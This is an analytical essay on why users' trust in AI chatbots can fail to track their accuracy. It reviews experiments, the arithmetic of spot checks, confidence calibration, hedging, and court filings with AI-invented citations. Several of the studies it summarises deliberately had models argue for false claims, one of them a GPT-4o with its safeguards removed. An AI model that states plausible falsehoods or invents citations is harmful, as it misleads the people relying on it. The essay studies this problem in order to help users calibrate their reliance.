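A user can trust one chatbot more than another even if it makes twice as many errors, because its errors are more plausible and she misses them. Making errors more plausible raises her trust just as fixing them would, so her trust can't reliably match a chatbot's accuracy unless she has another way to find out about its errors.

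The Radboud study fits this pattern. Readers rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong information about as highly as a curt one that was correct. If they had noticed the errors, we would expect them to have rated the fluent chatbot lower.

Costello and colleagues measured trust before and after conversations that contained many false claims. In their first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of the model GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Trust in generative AI rose on a seven-point scale whichever side the model took:

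| | Argued for the conspiracy theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant claims that were clearly false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Change in belief (out of 100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Change in trust in AI (1 to 7) | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Rating of the arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Rating for new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |

The model that made more false statements gained more trust. Participants also found the two versions about equally unbiased. They rated their trust before the researchers told them about the deception, so they had probably not yet noticed most of the errors.

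The extra gain in trust was small, however, and the falsehoods may not have caused it. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with their suspicions, and they did find it more collaborative than one that argued against it. The experiment is therefore less convincing evidence that lying earns more trust than honesty. It is better evidence that people can trust AI more after a conversation full of errors they missed.

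The second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, found a similar difference in trust, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078). One sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for all four experiments combined, with higher trust among people whom the model had argued out of a theory. That conflicts with the paper's abstract, its discussion and the results of the first two experiments, so it may be a mistake.

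Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side the model took. Frequent users were harder to persuade, possibly because they had seen AI make more mistakes. If missed errors raise trust, they may make users more likely to believe later ones.

### When errors become common

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether users notice when a system starts making many more errors. At Paderborn University, 131 people classified 216 images alone, then classified the same images in a later session with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last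 72.

Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. The ratings did not clearly change after the block with 75% accuracy, but they did change after the blocks with 60% and 45%. Peters and Scharlau conclude that people noticed the decline only once errors had become frequent or had continued for some time.

The timing of the ratings explains part of the delay. The rating after the 75% block also covered the block before it, when the advice was 90% accurate. Across those 48 images, participants would have received about eight wrong recommendations instead of the usual five. That increase is hard to notice even for someone who recognises every error. Before the next rating, they would have received about 23 wrong recommendations.

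Trust probably fell, although the paper is inconsistent about this. Its abstract reports a rise, and the signs of the figures in its results table would normally mean a rise too. But its results text and discussion both report a fall in trust and a rise in distrust. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Tobias Peters, one of the researchers, also describes a fall and adds that neither rating returned to its original level after the advice improved.

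People's use of the advice recovered more fully than their ratings did. With 90% accurate advice, they performed as well after the bad spell as before it, and better than they had alone. They also said they were using the advice as much as they had at the start.

People noticed that the AI had become worse, but they often missed its individual errors. Over the whole session, they accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Some would have made the same mistakes without advice, but the earlier session, in which they answered alone, makes it possible to separate those cases. When wrong advice contradicted a correct answer that a person had given alone, the person switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. When correct advice contradicted a wrong answer, the person switched 74% of the time, so people could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

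About half of the participants were told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This did not improve their performance. They gained slightly less from correct advice than the other participants, and wrong advice harmed them about as much. Nahar and colleagues had more success with a warning, perhaps because it appeared beside every answer, while the Paderborn participants received their instruction only before they started. Peters and Scharlau mention another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance.

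Participants who trusted the AI more tended to gain more from its correct advice and lose more from its wrong advice. The two correlations were almost equally strong (0.38 and −0.39), as we would expect if trust made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when to follow it.

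## Whether reliance can stay calibrated when users cannot check the answers

Suppose the quiz writer uses two chatbots for a year and notices errors in 4% of each one's answers. The first is wrong 4% of the time, and she catches every error. The second is wrong 20% of the time, and she catches a fifth of its errors. Her experience of the two is the same, even though the second is wrong five times as often.

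This follows from the earlier formula for apparent accuracy. The error rate a user sees is e·d, where e is the system's true error rate and d is her detection rate. Many combinations of e and d give the same result:

| True error rate | Detection rate | Errors she sees in 1,000 answers | Errors she misses | Share of the answers she accepts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 40 | 0 | 0% |
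| 8% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 40 | 360 | 38% |

The last column matters most to her, because those answers end up in the quiz.

She can't learn which row she is in from more experience of this kind. After 10,000 answers she will have a precise estimate of e·d, but her experience would be the same in every row, so by Bayes' rule she has no reason to shift belief from one row to another. If she knows only that her detection rate is between 20% and 100%, she can conclude only that the chatbot is wrong between 4% and 20% of the time. To narrow that range, she needs information from outside her own reading of the answers.

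A second reader could help estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose a friend independently reads the same 1,000 answers from the second chatbot and also catches 40 of its 200 errors. Only about eight errors will be on both lists, which suggests that many others are on neither. With the first chatbot, the two lists would be identical. The method is unreliable if both readers tend to miss the same errors, because their lists will then overlap more, even when both have missed most of the errors.

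### Reliance without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a direct test of what people do without outside information. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who adopted its answer in that last conversation:

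| | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students received no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how many students the assistant persuaded.

The two rows come from separate experiments, so the researchers ran a third and assigned feedback at random. This time the student had answered the last question correctly and confidently, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

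In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 out of 7), but they relied on both equally.

Ordinary use may be easier, since most chatbots aren't told to argue for falsehoods. The researchers also made sure that the assistant agreed with half of each student's first answers, and that half of those answers were wrong. Students therefore couldn't judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them, as people often do.

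### Agreement with the user's own view

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested how people's agreement with a model affects their reliance on it. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own, but never learned the outcomes.

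Each person first saw predictions from one of three models on 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen because people tend to feel confident about them. All three models were right 70% of the time, but one matched most people's predictions in every case, another in 70% of cases and the third in 40%. On the next ten cases, which were harder, all three models made identical predictions. People who had seen the model with 100% agreement switched to its predictions more often than people who had seen the one with 40% agreement, even when the model was wrong.

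The agreeable model was also the least useful. Most people were wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the agreeable model made the same six mistakes. People relied least on the disagreeable model, even though it was the only one that got all six right. It was wrong on six other cases that most people got right.

Judging a model by agreement can work for users who know the subject. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly a fraction h of the time, a chatbot does so a fraction r of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

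agreement = h·r + (1 − h)·(1 − r)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a chatbot that is 95% accurate | Agreement with a chatbot that is 80% accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

Suppose a user compares two chatbots, one more accurate than the other, by how often each agrees with the user's own answers to yes-or-no questions. An expert can tell them apart after enough questions, but someone who is guessing will agree with each about half the time and learn nothing about which is more accurate. Agreement is therefore least informative for the users who most need help.

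*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites an earlier experiment in which people guessed the years of historical events and learned, without feedback, to favour better human advisers. Even someone who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed can see that 1450 is absurd, and can trust the adviser who suggested it less. A yes-or-no answer gives no such clue, and a fluent explanation can make a poor answer seem plausible.

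In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended on the model's accuracy, and how often it had agreed with people, a misleading cue, no longer had a significant effect.

### Feedback on individual answers

Users can also learn how accurate a system is by seeing how its predictions turn out. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared this outcome feedback with explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. Across two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some people saw a chart of the factors behind its predictions, some learned what each couple had decided, some got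 both, and some got neither.

Feedback raised the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by only 0.1 to 0.15, and most of those increases were not statistically significant. (Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice "behavioral trust", but it measures reliance.)

Accuracy improved less than reliance did. Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where the reduction could be due to chance. One reason accuracy didn't improve more is that feedback raised the share of estimates that moved past the AI's prediction from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%. People often went against the AI after following it on an earlier couple and finding that their own first estimate had been better.

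A single outcome is poor evidence of whether a probability estimate was good. If an AI gives couples a 70% chance of a second date and is perfectly calibrated, three in ten of those couples still won't want one. A user who turns against the AI after each disappointment is reacting mostly to luck. Feedback on many predictions together, such as the accuracy figure Lu and Yin revealed, avoids this problem.

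Feedback also did little to help people decide which answers to accept. In the first of the experiments with GPT-4.5, students who received feedback became warier of a bad assistant. Yet on the last question, which was always one they had been unsure about, the assistant persuaded them about as often when it argued for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%). Students could tell true answers from false ones to some extent when they knew something about the subject. In their first conversations, about questions they felt confident answering, students in the first two experiments accepted 84% of the true answers that contradicted theirs and 57% of the false ones.

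Outside experiments, users may never find out whether an AI's answer was right. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about diet or career may wait years for a result, and even then other causes could explain it.

### What a clean run of spot checks proves

The quiz writer can get feedback sooner by checking a random sample of the chatbot's answers, including ones that look fine. If she can't judge them herself, she could pay an expert to check a few.

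Suppose she checks n random answers and finds no errors. If the chatbot were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 checks and 4.8% for 59. So 59 random checks without an error support an error rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. This means a chatbot with an error rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 checks less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the chatbot's error rate is below 5%, because that chance also depends on what she believed before checking.

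| Error rate she wants to rule out | Random checks needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time is below the 5% limit, but it has only a 9% chance of getting through 59 checks without an error. If the quiz writer decides in advance to allow one error, she needs 93 checks.

The two chatbots from the start of the section are easier to tell apart. In 59 random checks of each, she would find about two errors on average from the one with a 4% error rate and about 12 from the one with a 20% error rate. Before each check, she could also write down whether she would have doubted the answer. If she had doubted only two of the 12 wrong answers, she would know that her detection rate is low.

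The sample has to be random. If she checks only the answers she doubts, she will correct more errors per check but still won't know how many of the other answers are wrong. The checks also have to be accurate. If her encyclopedia fails to expose 30% of the errors, 59 checks that find no errors support only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 7%. She may have to start again if the developer changes the model or she begins asking about a new subject.

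With these precautions, people can calibrate their overall level of reliance even if they can't recognise most errors. They need a few dozen trustworthy checks, or an accuracy figure that someone else has measured on similar questions.

### When users stop checking

Checking takes time, so a user who has found no errors will be tempted to stop. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study what could happen if many users stopped. In the model, users interact repeatedly with developers, who offer either safe or unsafe AI. The researchers define trust as checking less often, which is closer to what others call reliance.

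Some users in the model always adopt the AI without checking, and others never adopt it. A third type checks every time and stops using the AI after a bad result. A fourth type starts the same way but checks only occasionally after a run of good results. If a user of this fourth type uses the AI 100 times and checks the first ten results and a tenth of the rest, she makes about 19 checks instead of 100.

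The payoffs show why checking matters. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its AI, making the AI safe costs 2, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 1. Over 100 possible uses, the developer's average earnings per use are:

| Users | Safe AI | Unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 8 | 9 |
| Check every time | 8 | 0.09 |

Developers earn slightly more from unsafe AI than from safe AI when no users check it. When all users check, a developer of unsafe AI loses each customer after one use. But if all developers offer safe AI, users who check waste their effort, so others copy the users who don't check. Once few users check, unsafe AI becomes more profitable again.

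Bashir and colleagues found three possible long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. The third occurs when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety and users can still check at least occasionally.

The model supports making checks easier and penalties larger, but it assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe, so it doesn't cover users who can't recognise a wrong answer. If a user's checks missed 80% of the problems, an unsafe developer would keep that user for much longer. The model also uses no data from real users, and real systems are rarely just safe or unsafe.

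### Choosing which answers to doubt

Even if the quiz writer knows that her chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, she doesn't know which answers to reject. A language model may hold some of that information. It assigns a probability to the answer it picks, and researchers can use this as the model's internal confidence, but users normally see only the text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers used the *AUC* to measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly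 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants scored about 0.6. To see what these scores mean in practice, suppose the quiz writer has 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and time to check 20. The table assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide.

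| How she picks 20 answers to check | AUC | Errors she finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 4 |
| Those she finds least convincing | 0.6 | 6 |
| Those with the lowest internal confidence | 0.75 | 9 |
| With perfect knowledge | 1 | 20 |

Internal confidence would be a real help, but she would still miss more than half of the errors.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length alone can therefore lead users to rely on a chatbot more than they should.

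Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were right, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

Yet participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps users little unless they can find a better one, and most participants knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

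### How informative stated confidence is

The models in that experiment are now old, and internal confidence isn't the same as the confidence a chatbot states. Newer tests suggest that stated confidence is still unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better than older ones. But two models beat the human tester, and larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated.

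A model's stated confidence can also depend on whether it is asked for words or a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, but in 80% when it used a number. A figure such as "95% confident" may therefore be less reliable than a phrase such as "fairly sure", even though it looks more precise.

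A chatbot can be well calibrated on average without helping users decide which answers to trust. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but the quiz writer can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. If it instead stated 95% confidence in half its answers and 65% in the rest, and was right at those rates, she could check only the less confident half and expect to find 17 or 18 of every 20 errors.

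Some current models may fall short on this second test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to judge writers' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. This was one unusual task, and models may do better on factual questions.

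A user without feedback can't tell whether her chatbot's stated confidence is informative, because it is another claim she can't check. Participants in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* bet less after confident errors, but only because they learned that the answers were wrong. Without that feedback, they couldn't have distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers. A user needs evidence from random checks that the chatbot's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones before she uses stated confidence to choose which answers to check.

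### Doubts that lead to checks

People rely less on answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but relied on 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this response helps. The researchers asked 404 people eight medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers chose these answers at random, so the hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

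| What participants saw | Share correct when the AI was right | Share correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Hedging AI, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedging AI, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Overall accuracy was 63.9% for people with the AI that never hedged and 72.8% for people with the one that hedged. People without AI answers did about as well as the second group, at 74.2%.

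An uninformative hedge probably helped by leading people to look elsewhere. Participants reported using their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The information that corrected them came from those searches, so hedges would have helped much less if participants had no other source to check.

Hedges also helped because the AI was often wrong. In the table, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By these rough estimates, hedging at random improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers to help.

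More detailed signs of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertain relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

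### What helps consumers check advice

Consumers often meet AI through a company's chatbot while they are trying to do something else, such as book a flight. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to such cases. They distinguish whether a consumer suspects that an answer is wrong, whether she checks it, and whether she relies on it in the end, which studies often confuse. Almost all the studies measured reliance, but few measured suspicion directly, so researchers often can't tell why an intervention worked or failed.

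People's accounts of checking may not be accurate either. In the medical experiment, participants who saw AI answers said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the links' titles.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, such a warning did not change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Links to sources did more to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make answers easier to check. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

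Reducing over-reliance on AI isn't enough if people also reject more right answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems with one of three aids: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied an answer. Each aid reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but in general none made people better at judging when to rely on the AI.

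Even an accurate score for the AI alone can lead consumers to expect far too much from using it. In a medical trial that the review cites, three language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. Members of the public who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Spot checks should therefore cover the whole process, including what users ask and how they interpret the replies.

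Companies can do some of this checking for their customers, and they may have a legal reason to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Such liability works like the penalty in Bashir and colleagues' model.

Blanchard and colleagues consider descriptions of where an AI tends to fail more promising than general warnings for helping people choose which answers to doubt. In one set of experiments, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. But someone has to discover where the AI fails by checking enough answers of each kind. If the quiz writer wanted to rule out a 5% error rate separately for treaties, rivers and films, she would have to check 59 answers on each topic, or 177 in all,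 and find no errors.

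## What happens to trust and use outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, people used one AI system and learned of its errors within minutes, if at all. In everyday life, people choose their own tools, often use several, and may find out about a mistake months later. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Missing Pieces* that most studies measure trust only once, and that most test hypothetical or low-stakes decisions. Their own study followed people whose income was at stake.

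### Gig drivers and an earnings forecast

The 51 participants drove or delivered for companies such as Uber and DoorDash in four US cities. For seven days, a tool recommended which hours each of them should work and estimated what they would earn, using the average of what other drivers had earned at the same times. They could ignore the advice. After each day, they rated their trust in the tool from 1 to 5 and reported whether they had earned as much as estimated. The researchers avoided presenting the tool as AI.

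Even a good forecast like this will often be wrong. Drivers felt they had earned about the estimated amount on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%.

According to the researchers' model, trust on the first day was about 0.4 points lower among drivers who fell short of the estimate than among those who met or beat it. The gap shrank every day and was gone by the fourth or fifth. This fits the Bayesian benchmark, in which a failure matters less to someone who has more experience with the system. But 18 of the 51 drivers didn't complete all seven days. If the most disappointed drivers left, the gap would have shrunk even if nobody had become more forgiving.

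Earnings also affected reliance. The researchers counted drivers as still relying on the tool unless they planned to use it less, paused it or missed the next day's survey. Among drivers with equal trust ratings, those who had met or beaten the estimate were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it. The trust ratings themselves did not significantly predict reliance. (A driver who simply forgot a survey counted as having stopped, so the measure is rough.)

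Chen and colleagues gave different drivers different versions of the tool:

| How the tool showed expected earnings | Trust before use | Trust during use | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily totals | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Weekly total with a range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range, described as what an average driver would earn | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

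The last two columns are adjusted estimates, useful only for comparing versions. Drivers with the last version trusted it least but were among the most likely to keep relying on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this version gave them realistic expectations. They also warn that unhappy drivers with other versions may have quit instead of reporting low trust, which would make trust in those versions look too high. With about 13 drivers per version, the differences may not appear in a larger study.

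Interviews with seven of the drivers showed that it can be hard to say what counts as an error. Two wrongly thought the estimates left out tips and bonuses, so they judged the tool against the wrong figure. Another lost trust partly because the bottom of the range seemed impossibly low, although the tool's users included a man who delivered by bicycle. Three said their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. Early errors also reduced reliance the most in some experiments.

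### Wrong advice from a shopping assistant

The tool never broke down, so the drivers' ratings can't show how people react to a plainly false answer. Sayyed Khawar Abbas, Hafiz Muhammad Junaid and Aseel Smerat tested this with online shoppers in a study published in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* on 17 August 2026. Abbas's university, Corvinus University of Budapest (2026), had given ethics approval to what appears to be the same project, titled *When AI Gets It Wrong*.

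*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which 590 people from 15 European countries each read a short scenario where a shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination. People who read about the hallucination averaged 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate version.

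The researchers then modelled how the disappointment might affect people's intentions. The more the assistant violated people's expectations, the more sceptical they became and the more they wanted to check. People who reacted this way also tended to think the assistant less competent and to adjust their trust more. People who adjusted their trust more were less inclined to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more inclined to complain about it to others.

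Once the model included the adjustment of trust, the wrong answer had no significant *direct* effect on any of these intentions, so lost trust could explain the harm the error did. But the researchers randomly assigned only what people read, not how much trust they lost. Someone who already disliked shopping assistants might report both a large loss of trust and little wish to use one again, without the first causing the second.

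*AI hallucinations in tourism* found a similar result for travel planning in an experiment with 1,004 people. Errors reduced people's intention to follow an AI's itinerary only indirectly, by making it seem less accurate and, in turn, less useful and less trustworthy. If errors affect people only in this way, an error that nobody notices should not change their intentions.

In the shopping study, some people also received information meant to make the system more transparent, but it did not significantly soften their reaction to a wrong answer. In 25 interviews before the experiment, shoppers who had experienced such errors generally cared more about a fix for the underlying problem than about an apology.

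Both studies measured intentions, which may not match behavior. A shopper who says they will never use an assistant again may return the next week because it is quick. People's general opinions of AI can be an equally poor guide to what they buy. Most Americans say they don't trust AI, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, yet participants in a University of California experiment were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI's summary of its reviews than after reading a human's. The AI also hallucinated 60% of the time when the researchers asked it questions about the products, but that figure doesn't cover the summaries, so it doesn't show that false claims in them made participants more likely to buy.

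### Rising use and limited trust

AI use has grown quickly in some jobs. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at a firm for the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks adds that many law students worry about relying on AI and that some law schools bar it for most coursework.

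People can therefore use AI widely while doubting it, but this doesn't show that their trust has fallen. To show that, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question about trust, in the same words, in different years. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Shopping Is Limited As Shoppers Verify On Websites* describes an industry survey in which only about half of shoppers "fully" trusted AI recommendations. A later survey that asked whether people trusted them "somewhat" could find a much higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind. People asked whether they trust "AI" may also be thinking of its accuracy, the companies that sell it or its effect on jobs.

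If use does rise while trust falls, one explanation is that AI can be useful even when it is often wrong. Suppose a chatbot's answer saves a lawyer an hour if it is right and takes ten minutes to check, and that the check always catches errors. The chatbot then saves time overall as long as more than a sixth of its answers are right. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who tracks AI's errors in court cases, has had to work around hallucinations in his own work, but he told Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that he still thinks the gain in efficiency is worth it.

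People who doubt an AI's answers may also check them more. In the shopping survey, people who had consulted an AI said they then checked details on retailers' sites, search engines and forums. The survey came from the IAB, a trade body for online advertising, whose members benefit if shoppers keep visiting other sites. It also relied on shoppers' own reports, which may overstate how much they checked, since people in the medical experiment described earlier overstated how often they had used an AI's sources.

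Others may feel they have little choice but to use AI. A summer associate who hopes for a permanent job may not want to work more slowly than her colleagues. Hicks notes that people who represent themselves in court often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Their use of AI is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it.

Finally, the surveys may be reaching different people each year. Most of the summer associates in the 2026 survey can't have been summer associates in 2025. Even if the population stays the same, average trust among users can change when more people start using AI. Suppose 80 of 100 people use AI in the first year and rate their trust at 70 out of 100. In the second year they give the same rating, but 16 of the other 20, who are more cautious, start using it and rate their trust at 40. Average trust among users falls from 70 to 65, although nobody has lost trust.

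Averages can also hide how individuals react, in both surveys and experiments. To learn how a person responded to an error, researchers would have to question her repeatedly and know both when the error happened and when she found out. Survey respondents also can't report errors they never noticed.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court records are a rare source of evidence about errors that users missed, because an opponent or judge may check a filing long after it was submitted. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by an AI, typically citations of cases that don't exist. The database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It can't include false citations that no court noticed.

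*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date.

Publicity and punishment did not prevent the earlier rise. The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the story would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, and called that hope naive. Ochsner reported that by December 2025 Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day.

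The fall in 2026 may partly reflect the time cases take to reach the database. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, courts had by then decided about 1,630 of the cases now in it (944 before 2026, 462 in the first quarter and roughly 225 in the first half of the second), so Charlotin added about 175 of them later. The figures for recent months will probably rise in the same way, so the 117 cases since the start of October are weak evidence of a steep drop. The 19% fall between the first quarter and the third is better evidence, though that gap may narrow too.

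British figures have not yet shown a fall. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Some of the 24 additions may be older cases that had only just been discovered.

If the worldwide number of invented citations is falling, their rate among filings written with AI has probably fallen even faster, because more filings seem to be written with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026. More than a third of the lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI use.

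Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Better AI is a more plausible main cause than fear of punishment, because most cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them have probably never been to court, and a bar association can't discipline them.

Punishment doesn't always work on lawyers either. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited them in the next sentence. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a brief that admitted "a serious error" contained more fictitious cases, bringing the total in the papers to 23 fake citations. These stories are a biased sample for judging whether sanctions work, because a lawyer who is caught once and checks every citation from then on never appears in the database again.

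The errors may also be becoming harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A search can expose an invented case, but somebody has to read the decision to discover that a quotation from a real case is false. A fall in the number of reported errors could therefore come partly from a lower detection rate, just as a chatbot can seem more accurate because its errors have become more plausible.

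Even 2,334 cases are few compared with the number of documents that courts receive, and Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the law. But his database can't show what share of invented citations courts catch, or how many of the people who submitted them stopped using AI.

### Learning of an error late

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* at first stood by citations that ChatGPT had invented, even when the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases. They then submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, so misplaced trust was only part of the problem. Still, anyone who asks a chatbot to confirm its own answer risks getting more invented material.

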